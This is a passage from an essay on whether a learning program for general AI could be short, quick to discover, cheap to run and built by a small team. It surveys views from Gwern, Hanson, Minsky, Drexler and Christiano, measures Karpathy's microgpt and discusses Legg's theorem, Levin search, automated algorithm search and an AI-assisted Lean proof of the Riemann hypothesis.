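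About three H100 chips use that much power, and together they hold 240 gigabytes in their own memory. A trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, so better algorithms would not be enough with those chips. Still, the person who made the best-known argument for using more computation now hopes to use far less electricity. He expects part of the saving to come from new algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware.

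### Gwern: the same simple network, made much larger

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen predicted more specifically that once researchers have a network design that works on almost anything, they only need to train larger versions on more data for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. His main evidence was GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used much the same design, but it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do.

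Gwern explained why predicting text might lead to general ability. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, learning words brings it to 3 or 4, and a model at 1 to 2 bits writes sentences that sound human. He wrote that people reach about 0.7 bits. The remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. Always choosing the right pronoun for a person saves less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice a wrong one. To remove the last errors, the model has to keep track of who is alive, what causes what and what people want.

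He also answered the worry that a large model would simply memorise its data. A network can store thousands of sums in less space than a general method of addition would take. With enough examples, though, the stored list becomes larger than the method, and training favours the method.

This argument explains why a simple program could be enough and also why it would be expensive. Gwern used a formula that OpenAI's researchers had fitted to their results,

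loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower the loss only to 1.24, and halving it would take nearly two million times as much. If the most valuable abilities come with the last small reductions, reaching them by scale alone costs a great deal.

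Gwern expected the cost to fall eventually. He noted that smaller networks with the same performance exist, and that it is easier to make something efficient once it works. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which a small company could raise. In his account, most laboratories lacked the willingness to bet that money on a simple method.

He contrasted this with what he called the weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind. On that view, researchers have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, roughly matching the parts of a mammal's brain, and then make each part large. Such a program would be longer and take longer to find, and it would still need a lot of computation.

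In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern credited progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. He considered years of automated search for better network designs a waste compared with enlarging a standard one. He suspected that design would matter less and less at large scale, so that even networks without attention might do as well. In notes from 2025, he admitted that networks without attention had remained distinctly inferior and that nobody used them in practice.

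Gwern and Sutton disagree about continual learning. Gwern predicted that it would emerge in large models if developers kept training them during use. In 2025 he wrote that research still supported this, though nobody was doing it in practice. Sutton and Javed think that it needs a new algorithm, because updating a whole network on a single example damages what the network has already learned. Their view implies that part of the short program is still missing, while Gwern's implies that the main ideas are already known and what remains is computation.

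### Hanson: thousands of small insights and a great deal of knowledge

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that there was a compact core to find. One of his first examples in his collection with Yudkowsky is Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early on that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. The team never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

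Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that a large community of builders and users has to accumulate them. This argument is about discovery and team size, and has little bearing on the program's length.

Hanson based his argument against a short program on the importance of knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote down common-sense facts by hand in a logical language. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people would therefore have to enter knowledge until the systems could read and learn for themselves. Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky thought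 that Cyc understood almost nothing about the world.

Today's leading AI systems do not use Cyc. In 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have the wrong content or format, but he still expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Language models support half of his position, because they need a vast amount of human knowledge, which developers supply by training them on so much of what people have written. But that knowledge comes in as data, so the learning program can stay short.

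### Minsky and Drexler: intelligence as many parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the classic description of a mind made of many parts. He called the parts agents and held that none is intelligent alone. In his best-known example, a child stacks blocks with the help of an agent called Builder. Builder only switches on other agents, which choose a place to start, add a block or decide when to stop. The agent that adds a block relies on still simpler ones that find it, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky thought that people are intelligent because they have many different methods like these, not because of one perfect principle. He believed that evolution supplied some of the methods and that each person develops more.

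Sutton agrees with Minsky that a finished mind is very complicated, but Minsky thinks more of that complexity has to be present before learning begins. The size of the genome doesn't rule out Minsky's view, and Legg's limit on what short predictors can learn supports it if intelligence requires learning very complex patterns.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each doing a limited job such as translating text or designing a circuit. One of these services would develop new ones. The collection could then take on any task by building a service for it, even though no single program had every ability.

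If Drexler is right, one team is unlikely to build general intelligence by itself, because the services would come from research and development across the whole economy. His view gives less reason to think that the learning program is long, because developers could train thousands of separate services with the same short program and different data.

### Christiano: valuable ideas rarely lie unused

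Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion about small teams without relying on a theory of the mind. In written discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021, he argued that making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. Small ideas with huge effects should therefore be rare in machine learning, because so many people are looking for them that someone would already have found them. He thought the Wright brothers had so little competition in building an aeroplane partly because the first aeroplanes were not worth much.

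Yudkowsky accepted that inventions often take a lot of work, but not that general intelligence must take billions of dollars. He said that a discovery might need 20 or even 200 people, and that core research groups often don't work well above about 50. Rob Bensinger, who took his side, argued that an invention's effects depend on how it works, not on what earlier inventions did. He also pointed to Andrew Wiles, who worked in secret for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Rohin Shah answered that if sudden breakthroughs are rare across many fields, a probability of about 5% is still a reasonable starting point, and a much higher number needs a specific reason.

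Byrnes's counterexamples to this kind of argument include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. The suitcase is weak evidence, because few people were looking for a better one and nobody stood to make a trillion dollars from it. Bitcoin is better evidence, because cryptographers had tried to create digital cash since the 1980s and the main components existed for years before someone combined them in 2008. Both searches were far smaller than today's AI industry.

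Christiano's argument is also weaker if most of the searchers are trying the same ideas, which was Carmack's reason for working apart from the big laboratories. Carmack said in Amii's 2023 announcement that AI had plenty of money, computers and data but was "still dominated by fashions".

### Who won the debate depends on the claim

In 2023 a reader reviewed the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that could begin to be checked by then. For each one, the reviewer asked whether what happened would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson did slightly better overall, though the reviewer thought that weighting the predictions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

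Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on his expectation that AI would arrive before computer simulations of individual human brains. Hanson won on computation, against Yudkowsky's guess about the desktop computer, and on sharing. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to use such different designs that one project's improvements wouldn't help the others, but most of the field settled on the transformer, and an improvement to it can help almost everyone.

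The reviewer found it hard to decide whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about insights. Yudkowsky looks right if "a few insights" means that the program will be simple, although the reviewer could not find a clear prediction of this in the debate. Hanson looks right if the phrase means that little work will be needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements to GPT-3. One commenter disagreed and bet that within two or three years a very simple program would match GPT-4 with at most two new insights.

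Another commenter objected to the verdict on computation, because a laptop can run a fairly capable language model once someone else has trained it. The reviewer replied that models that run on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky's guess was about a mind that could also learn.

Yudkowsky does best on the program's length, and Hanson does best on running cost and team size. Who does best on ease of discovery depends on whether a small improvement counts as an insight.

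| | Length: is the program short? | Discovery: is it quick to find? | Running cost: is it cheap to run? | Team: can a small group build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Hoped so | Expected trial and error | Yes, on machines as fast as those of 1950 | Gave no estimate |
| Yudkowsky, 2008–2011 | Yes | About ten insights, perhaps one or two | Yes, perhaps on a desktop | Yes |
| Carmack | Yes, tens of thousands of lines | About half a dozen insights | Needs massive scale, but on hardware that will soon be common | One person could write it; a larger team is more likely to find it |
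| Byrnes | Yes | Probably 5 to 25 years, very uncertain | Yes, on one graphics card | Yes, once the main idea works |
| Sutton | Simple general methods | Needs new ideas | No in 2019; now aims for 20 watts | Is trying with a small laboratory |
| Gwern | Yes | Main ideas already known in 2020 | No, at least for the first system | Yes, with enough money and conviction |
| Hanson | No, it needs vast content | No, thousands of small insights | No | No |
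| Minsky | No, many different methods | Not part of his argument | Not part of his argument | Not part of his argument |
| Drexler | General ability needs no single program | Gradual | Not part of his argument | No, it takes a wide range of developers |
| Christiano | Not part of his argument | Unlikely in a crowded field | Expects large investment | Unlikely |

Four questions remain in dispute: how short a working program is when you count everything it relies on, how many experiments it takes to find one, how much computation better programs can save, and how much of the work a small group can do without a large organisation.

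## How short the transformer's program is

Andrej Karpathy worked for about ten years, across several projects, to reduce language models to their essentials. The result is microgpt, the 200-line program that learns to invent first names, which he says he cannot simplify any further. It is a good test of the length claim because it covers the whole process of training and using a transformer without any neural network library.

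### The parts of microgpt

The tokenizer takes three lines of code. It collects its characters from the data, so the same program could learn from a file of city names or short poems.

The code for automatic differentiation, which carries out backpropagation, takes about 40 lines. It stores each number along with the numbers it was computed from and its slope with respect to each of them. If c = a × b, the slope of c with respect to a is b. Karpathy gives the example L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Changing a affects L by two routes, through the product with a slope of 3 and directly with a slope of 1, so the total slope is 4. A 14-line function works back from the loss to the weights, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding the results. The whole network needs rules for only six operations: addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials and replacing negative numbers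 with zero.

The network itself takes about 45 lines, including attention and the small network that follows it. Some of these lines keep training stable when there are many layers. They rescale the numbers before each step to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. They also add each step's output to its input instead of replacing the input, so the slopes can pass back through many layers without fading.

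The optimiser, Adam, takes 11 lines. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent slopes g, and another, v, of their squares:

m ← 0.85m + 0.15g

v ← 0.99v + 0.01g²

weight ← weight − r × m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero. The step size r starts at 0.01 and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. Dividing by √v̂ makes a weight with small but consistent slopes move about as far as one with large slopes.

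The remaining code loads the data, creates random starting weights, runs the training loop and prints 20 invented names.

Karpathy's source file is about 9,300 bytes, or about 6,700 bytes (54,000 bits) in roughly 155 lines without the comments. A file compressor would shrink it further, so 54,000 bits is an upper limit on the program's description length in Python. Carmack's estimate for AGI is 3 to 30 million bits, which is 60 to 600 times longer.

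As written, microgpt only invents names. To train something like GPT-2 with it, a programmer would supply different data and increase four settings: the number of layers, the width of each layer, the length of text the network can take in and the number of separate attention calculations. The programmer would also need to add a line or two of code to keep the program from crashing. Python by default stops any program that nests about 1,000 calls, and the function that works back through the calculation calls itself once for each product in a sum. At the width of GPT-2's smallest version, 768 numbers, one step of the network adds up 3,072 products.

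Newer models also encode the positions of tokens differently, share keys and values between attention calculations, or send each token through only some of the network's weights. Karpathy regards these as additions to an otherwise unchanged structure. Each takes between a few lines of code and a few dozen, so a current design would probably still fit in several hundred lines.

### The language, the settings and the data

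The Python interpreter that runs microgpt is hundreds of thousands of lines long, but microgpt uses only a small part of it, mainly lists, loops, arithmetic and random numbers. Other programmers have rewritten the program in Rust, Zig and JavaScript, so its shortness does not depend on anything peculiar to Python. Nicholas Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* describes an even smaller program, about 3,000 bytes of C, that runs an already trained GPT-2 but cannot train one.

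The source file also contains numbers that people chose by trial, such as the 0.85 and 0.99 in the optimiser. Karpathy writes that for large models one wrong setting can waste millions of dollars of computation, so teams run many smaller experiments first. In February 2026, the time needed to reach GPT-2's level on the leaderboard for *nanochat*, his larger teaching project, was cut from 2.91 hours to 2.76, partly by processing a million tokens before each update of the weights. Such settings add almost nothing to the program's length, since a hundred of them, each given to three digits, take about 1,000 bits.

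The trained weights and the data are much longer than the program even in this toy case. Python stores each of microgpt's 4,192 weights in 64 bits, so the weights take about 270,000 bits, five times the length of the code. The training data, a list of names, takes about 1.8 million bits.

The *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, run by Matt Mahoney, ranks compression programs by how small they can make a billion bytes of Wikipedia. It adds the size of the decompression program to the score, which guards against a short program doing well only because its author has hidden knowledge in it. If an author put a dictionary into the program, every byte of it would count towards the score.

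NNCP, which heads the ranking, compresses the text to about 107 million bytes. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, by NNCP's creator Fabrice Bellard, describes the method. A neural network predicts each piece of text before seeing it and then learns from the result, processing each sample only once. The better the predictions, the fewer bits the compressor has to store. The decompressor starts from the same untrained network and repeats the same learning as it recovers the text, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the trained weights. The larger transformer in the paper has 35.7 million weights, which at four bytes each would take up 143 million bytes, more than the whole compressed text.

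This is good evidence that the network's knowledge comes from the data. It also shows that a learner can start with very little, although compressing Wikipedia is a much narrower task than those people expect AGI to do.

### Post-training

To turn a model trained only to continue text into a useful assistant, developers next train it on example conversations, using the same algorithm with different documents. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, another model or a program that checks the answers.

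The code for all this can be short. According to its README, *nanochat* has 8,304 lines in 44 files, or 333,989 characters (2.7 million bits), covering everything from the tokenizer to a web page for chatting with the model. In the README's example, reinforcement learning raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems that the model solved from 4.6% to 7.6%. The model is tiny by current standards, so the result shows only that the steps fit into a small program.

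Reinforcement learning environments are harder to classify than human ratings and expert-written answers, which are clearly data. An environment for teaching programming, for instance, might contain a task, a simulated computer and a set of tests, all written as code to teach one kind of skill. Under the definitions used here, this code counts as data because the learning program stays the same when developers replace one environment with another.

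A critic could answer that this only moves the knowledge from the program into the lessons. The objection is strong if a system learns only the skills people have built lessons for, since engineers would then still be supplying Minsky's many methods one at a time, in separate files. It is weaker if practice on some tasks also improves performance on others. A human child needs lessons too, as Turing assumed his machine would, but people can also learn new jobs that nobody has prepared a course for.

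### Is everything else just efficiency?

A comment at the top of Karpathy's file describes it as the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." Most of the code developers use in practice falls under "everything else". PyTorch, the library nanochat runs on, has 1,190,840 lines, plus 476,501 lines of tests, according to an automated count, *pytorch / pytorch*.

Developers of large models need still more software to divide the work among thousands of chips. *TorchTitan* (2024), by Wanchao Liang and colleagues, presents one such library and compares its size with that of two older ones. TorchTitan's core has about 7,000 lines, against 93,000 for Megatron-LM and 94,000 for DeepSpeed. With supporting code, the totals are 9,000, 269,000 and 194,000. These counts somewhat understate the code TorchTitan needs, because it relies on features for distributed training that are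 now part of PyTorch, some of which it influenced. Its description length is therefore small only conditional on PyTorch.

| | Lines of code | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt, without comments | 155 | 54,000 |
| nanochat | 8,304 | 2.7 million |
| TorchTitan, core | 7,000 | 2 million |
| Megatron-LM, core | 93,000 | 30 million |
| PyTorch, without tests | 1,190,840 | 380 million |
| Weights of microgpt | | 270,000 |
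| Weights of nanochat's 1.9-billion-weight model | | 30 billion |
| Weights of GPT-3 (175 billion) | | 2.8 trillion |

*The bits for TorchTitan, Megatron-LM and PyTorch assume 40 characters a line, which is also nanochat's average. The last two rows assume 16 bits per weight.*

Whether the extra code belongs to the program depends on whether the program has to finish. Ordinary description length ignores running time, so on that measure Karpathy is right. A stricter measure, time-bounded description length, adds a deadline:

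Kᵗ(x) = the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps.

The ten-line chess function counts as a description of the complete dictionary of perfect moves only if its running time doesn't matter, because no real computer could finish running it. Similarly, microgpt is a valid short description of a large model's weights only if running time is ignored, since it handles one number at a time and at full scale would never finish in practice. Any program that a team could use must therefore include some of the code for speed.

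It is less clear how much of that code is necessary. A faster program is not always longer. One commenter on microgpt reported that a version using NumPy, a standard numerical library, and slopes worked out by hand ran about 250 times faster. Another wrote a 117-line variant that uses no libraries and removes several of the same bottlenecks. Coordinating thousands of chips does take more code. But the large libraries also support many network designs, kinds of chip and ways of dividing the work, and a single training run uses only some of these. The shortest program that could train a large model is probably much longer than microgpt and much shorter than PyTorch.

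The remark also covers changes that are not purely about speed. Splitting the work across chips should leave the learning unchanged. To check that the loss still converged, *TorchTitan* trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 3,000 steps with a simple division of the work and with more complicated ones. Sending each token through only part of the network, however, saves computation by changing the model. Such changes are part of the learning program on any measure, but they are short.

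Little of the remaining code is specific to intelligence. Routines that multiply large tables of numbers quickly would be just as useful for forecasting the weather, so it is reasonable to leave them out when estimating how complicated a learning mind has to be. They do add to a team's work unless they are already freely available, as they largely are in PyTorch.

### Legg's theorem

Legg proved that a predictor must be about n bits long to learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits, even if it has unlimited data, memory and time. This theorem seems at first to rule out a short program for general intelligence.

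The proof is short. Let p be any predictor, that is, a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. Now construct a sequence ω that always contradicts it:

x₁ = 1 − p(no bits), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

For example, if p first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw, ω is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. A child would see the pattern, but p gets every bit wrong.

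A program that prints ω needs only a copy of p and a few instructions that flip its guesses. If those instructions take c bits, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Suppose p can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n. It never learns ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. It follows that n < K(p) + c, or

K(p) > n − c.

Making the predictor give probabilities doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. So microgpt could never learn to predict some sequence whose description is only slightly longer than microgpt itself.

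A short program can learn many things far more complex than itself. For example, a random string of a billion bits, repeated forever, has a description length of about a billion bits, yet a very simple predictor can learn it by looking for a repeating block. The same predictor works for any other string repeated this way, because the complexity is in the data and the predictor only has to copy it. A language model learns much of what it knows, such as the names of cities or the spelling of words, in a similar way.

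Legg also shows which sequences require a long predictor. One small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program on its list whose output matches the bits seen so far. It can fail only on sequences that exceed the 2ⁿ-step limit. By the 400th bit, such a sequence may need more than 10^120 steps, which is Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. It is hard to see how any real-world process could produce such data.

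The small predictor is far too slow to make prediction easy. After 100 bits, it would need up to about 10^60 steps to make its next guess. Legg notes that the theorem still holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, so a short, fast predictor will fail on some sequences that short, fast programs can generate. For example, a small cipher program with a secret key can quickly produce bits that nobody without the key can predict.

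But people can't predict those bits either. The theorem applies to any computable learner. If a human brain is one, it starts from instructions that fit in the genome, so there must be fairly simple sequences that no person could ever learn. Yet people are generally intelligent. A program for AGI has to learn the patterns that people can learn, and the theorem gives no reason to think this takes a longer program than the one people are born with.

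Legg also concludes that in any given system of mathematics, once n passes a certain point, probably around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even when it does. He therefore expects that people will come to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

### How far the length claim holds

The length claim is true of the transformer if "the program" means the instructions that define the network and how it learns. These take tens of thousands of bits in microgpt, and probably a few hundred thousand with the design changes since GPT-2. A complete pipeline takes a few million bits on top of PyTorch. Including PyTorch brings the total to several hundred million, although most of those bits don't affect what the model learns.

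The evidence is less direct for general intelligence because nobody has a complete program to measure. If Sutton and Javed are right that today's models lack a method for continual learning, that method may be as short as the other parts, but no one can show this yet.

The amount of data large models need is a better reason for doubt than Legg's theorem. His definition of learning requires only that the errors stop eventually, and a program with more built-in knowledge might stop making them much sooner. Large models train on thousands of times more words than a person hears or reads in a lifetime. People may need less data partly because evolution gave them a head start, in which case a program that learns as efficiently as they do could be considerably longer than microgpt. The genome limits how much longer it would be, and even Yudkowsky's figure of 600 million bits is only about one and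 a half times the size of PyTorch.

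## Whether a short program is easy to find

A 4-kilobyte program fits on about two printed pages, and without its comments, Karpathy's microgpt is less than twice that length. But 4 kilobytes is 32,000 bits, so there are 2^32,000 strings of that length. How hard it is to find the right one depends almost entirely on what the searcher already knows.

### Trying every program

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to search through all possible programs that needs only a way to check an answer. It suits problems such as factoring, where it is hard to find two large prime numbers from their product but easy to check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

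Levin search, as Hutter (2002) describes it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, runs all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time. A program l bits long gets a share 2^(−l) of the computer's time, so a 3-bit program gets one eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1. The search checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

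Suppose a 3-bit program solves the problem in 5 steps, including the check. It gets one step in eight, so the whole search takes 40 steps. In general,

total time ≤ 2^l(p) × (time p needs to run and be checked).

An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turns instead. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version that works in rounds of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. In a round of t steps, each program p of length l(p) up to log₂ t bits restarts and runs for t × 2^(−l(p)) steps. The 3-bit program would finish in the 64-step round, when its turn is 8 steps long, after at most 126 steps in total. Restarting each round increases the number of steps by at most a factor of four.

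The factor 2^l(p) depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. Theorists therefore regard Levin search as close to optimal, since they care mostly about how running time grows as problems get larger. In practice the factor is ruinous. For a 4-kilobyte program it is

2^32,000 ≈ 10^9,633.

Shannon put the number of possible chess games at only 10^120. Suppose a searcher could perform 10^26 steps, as many operations as the largest training runs of 2025, and the right program needed just 1,000 steps to run. Levin search would then be guaranteed to find the program only if it were at most about 76 bits long, which is less than ten characters of text. The 4-kilobyte program may have a shorter equivalent, but it would have to be about 400 times shorter to meet that limit.

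Checking candidate programs is also difficult. Levin search works well only if the check is fast, and Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that do not fit its form. Nobody can tell from a learning program's first few outputs whether it is generally intelligent, so someone has to train it and then test what it has learned. Byrnes's figures imply that training a brain-like AI takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP would be enough for 5,000 such trials, which would let a blind search cover about 12 bits.

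### What known parts and partial success save

The best reply to the argument from Levin search is that researchers don't search that way. They start from methods that already work, and when a new idea helps a little, they keep it and build on it. A small calculation shows how strong this reply is.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, argued in 1985 that a machine could not solve problems as people do if it started from scratch each time. Chedid recounts his proposal to write each new program as a list of references to earlier solutions. The list can be far shorter than the programs it refers to, and every bit saved halves the search.

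Suppose our 4-kilobyte program consists of 20 parts, all of which are in a library of 1,000. Naming one part takes about 10 bits, so someone who has the library can describe the program in only 200 bits. That still leaves 1,000^20, or 10^60, combinations, which is too many to try. If the library holds larger parts and five of them are enough, there are 10^15 combinations, and a large computer could try them all if each test were quick. Doubling the size of the library adds only one bit per choice.

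Detecting partial success shortens the search even more. If the searcher could test each of the 20 parts separately, finding them all would take at most 20,000 tries, 1,000 for each part.

| What the searcher has | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| Only the programming language | 10^9,633 |
| 1,000 parts, of which the program uses 20 | 10^60 |
| 1,000 larger parts, of which the program uses 5 | 10^15 |
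| 1,000 parts, of which the program uses 20, and a separate test for each | 20,000 |

The last row is too optimistic for learning programs, because their parts often do nothing on their own. Backpropagation is useless without a network whose output changes smoothly with its weights. A good idea can also look bad because another part is missing or because the computer is too slow. Carmack suspected this had happened to some ideas from the 1970s.

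Earlier researchers also had to find everything in the library. The discovery claim depends on how many parts are still missing and whether a researcher who finds one would recognise it. Yudkowsky's ten insights and Carmack's half a dozen are guesses about the number of parts, and neither man estimated how easy each one would be to recognise.

### Short methods that people found late

Some very short algorithms took a long time to appear. Schoolchildren learn to multiply two-digit numbers with four small multiplications, which for 23 × 47 are 2 × 4, 2 × 7, 3 × 4 and 3 × 7. But three are enough: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 7 = 21 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 7) = 55. Subtracting the first two results from the third gives 26, and 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. Long numbers can be split in half and the trick repeated on each smaller multiplication, which saves a very large amount of work.

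People had been multiplying for thousands of years before Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in Moscow, found a faster method for large numbers in 1960. Andrey Kolmogorov had conjectured in a seminar that no method could do much better than the one taught in schools, and Karatsuba disproved this within about a week. Hardly anyone had been looking for a faster method, so the long delay does not show that one was hard to find.

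Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, or square tables of numbers, is a similar case. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Strassen showed that seven are enough:

M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

M₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

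The four entries of the answer are M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, M₃ + M₅, M₂ + M₄ and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. A programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as numbers, and repeat. For n-by-n matrices, the number of arithmetic operations then grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. Mathematicians had been multiplying matrices for over a century before this method was found.

Strassen's method for multiplying 2×2 matrices can be specified in 133 bits. Someone who already knows that it uses seven products of sums only has to choose 84 coefficients, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. There are about 10^40 ways to choose them. Many of these amount to the same method (reordering the products and flipping signs gives about 80 million versions), but a blind search would still have to try something like 10^30. Strassen worked by hand, so he must have tried far fewer.

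### Programs that look for learning programs

Several groups have automated the search for learning programs, so it is possible to see how much it costs with different starting points.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, describes a search for short learning programs built from only about 65 basic mathematical operations. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to predict and one to learn. The search kept a population of programs. It repeatedly took a small random sample, copied the best program in it, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program in the population. The programs had to learn to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs.

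Good programs were rare, as few as one in 10^12 candidates on some tasks. Each processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 candidates a second, so a thousand cores would need about one to six days to test 10^12. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation and then improved on them. Its best program classified 84.1% of images correctly, against 82.2% for a standard two-layer network. That is impressive for a search that started from so little, but the tasks were small enough that each test took a fraction of a millisecond.

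A second group at Google, Xiangning Chen and colleagues, started much closer to the goal in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They began with a version of Adam, the optimiser that microgpt also uses, and searched for a better one through a similar process of mutation and selection. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and ran on 100 of Google's chips for about three days. The whole search used roughly 3,000 chip-days, or at most about 10^22 FLOP. For comparison, they also sampled two million programs at random, and none was significantly better than the one they started from.

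After the researchers had tidied up the winning program by hand, they called it Lion. For each weight it keeps one running average m of the slopes g, where Adam keeps two:

weight ← weight − r × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Another term shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Lion moves every weight by the same amount and uses the slopes only to choose the direction. It cut the computation needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and on language models it did about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Lion is shorter than Adam and differs from it by a few symbols, yet finding it took hundreds of thousands of trials.

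*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes DiscoRL, which repeatedly adjusts one learning rule instead of trying separate candidates. Many agents learn to play video games, and a separate neural network determines how each agent updates itself. The whole process is smooth, so backpropagation can compute how to change that network to make the agents learn better. On 57 Atari games the resulting rule beat the learning rules people had designed, and it also worked on games not used in the search. The search ran on 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours, again at most about 10^22 FLOP, and used about as much play as three ordinary experiments on those games.

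The rule DiscoRL found is stored in the weights of a neural network, so it is much longer than a few lines of code. That length reduced the computation needed to find it. A small change to a weight makes a small difference to performance, and those differences show which way to adjust the weights, whereas a small change to a short program usually breaks it. So a short learning program can be harder to find than a long one that does the same job.

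In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), the user supplies a starting program and a test that scores it automatically. Language models propose edits, the system scores the results, and the best programs go back to the models as examples. Thousands of candidates can be enough, whereas an earlier system of the same kind needed millions. Testing one candidate may take hours. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method takes when applied twice. It also sped up a routine used to train the Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%.

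A language model can shorten the search for a program, as a very good code library would. If the right program is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it writes the whole program correctly about once in 10^46 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about once in 23,000. The model helps most with programs that resemble existing ones, because it learned its probabilities from code that people had already written. An idea unlike anything in the training data may get a very low probability even if it is simple.

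### How long the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution even though nobody had found one. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude.

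Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

The first version of the proof had 175,187 files and 17.5 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version came to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had joked that it was more than 250,000.

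Volunteers tried to shorten the proof. Deleting everything the final theorem never used would have saved at most about 8%, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and some colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, while the original was 230 times as long. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

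At 40 characters a line, 76,000 lines is about 24 million bits, near the top of the range that Carmack's estimate implies for AGI. Much of that is not specific to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Jay, the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original version of the proof, and the rest built mathematical tools, many of which Mathlib had never contained. The proof would be much shorter with a library that already included them.

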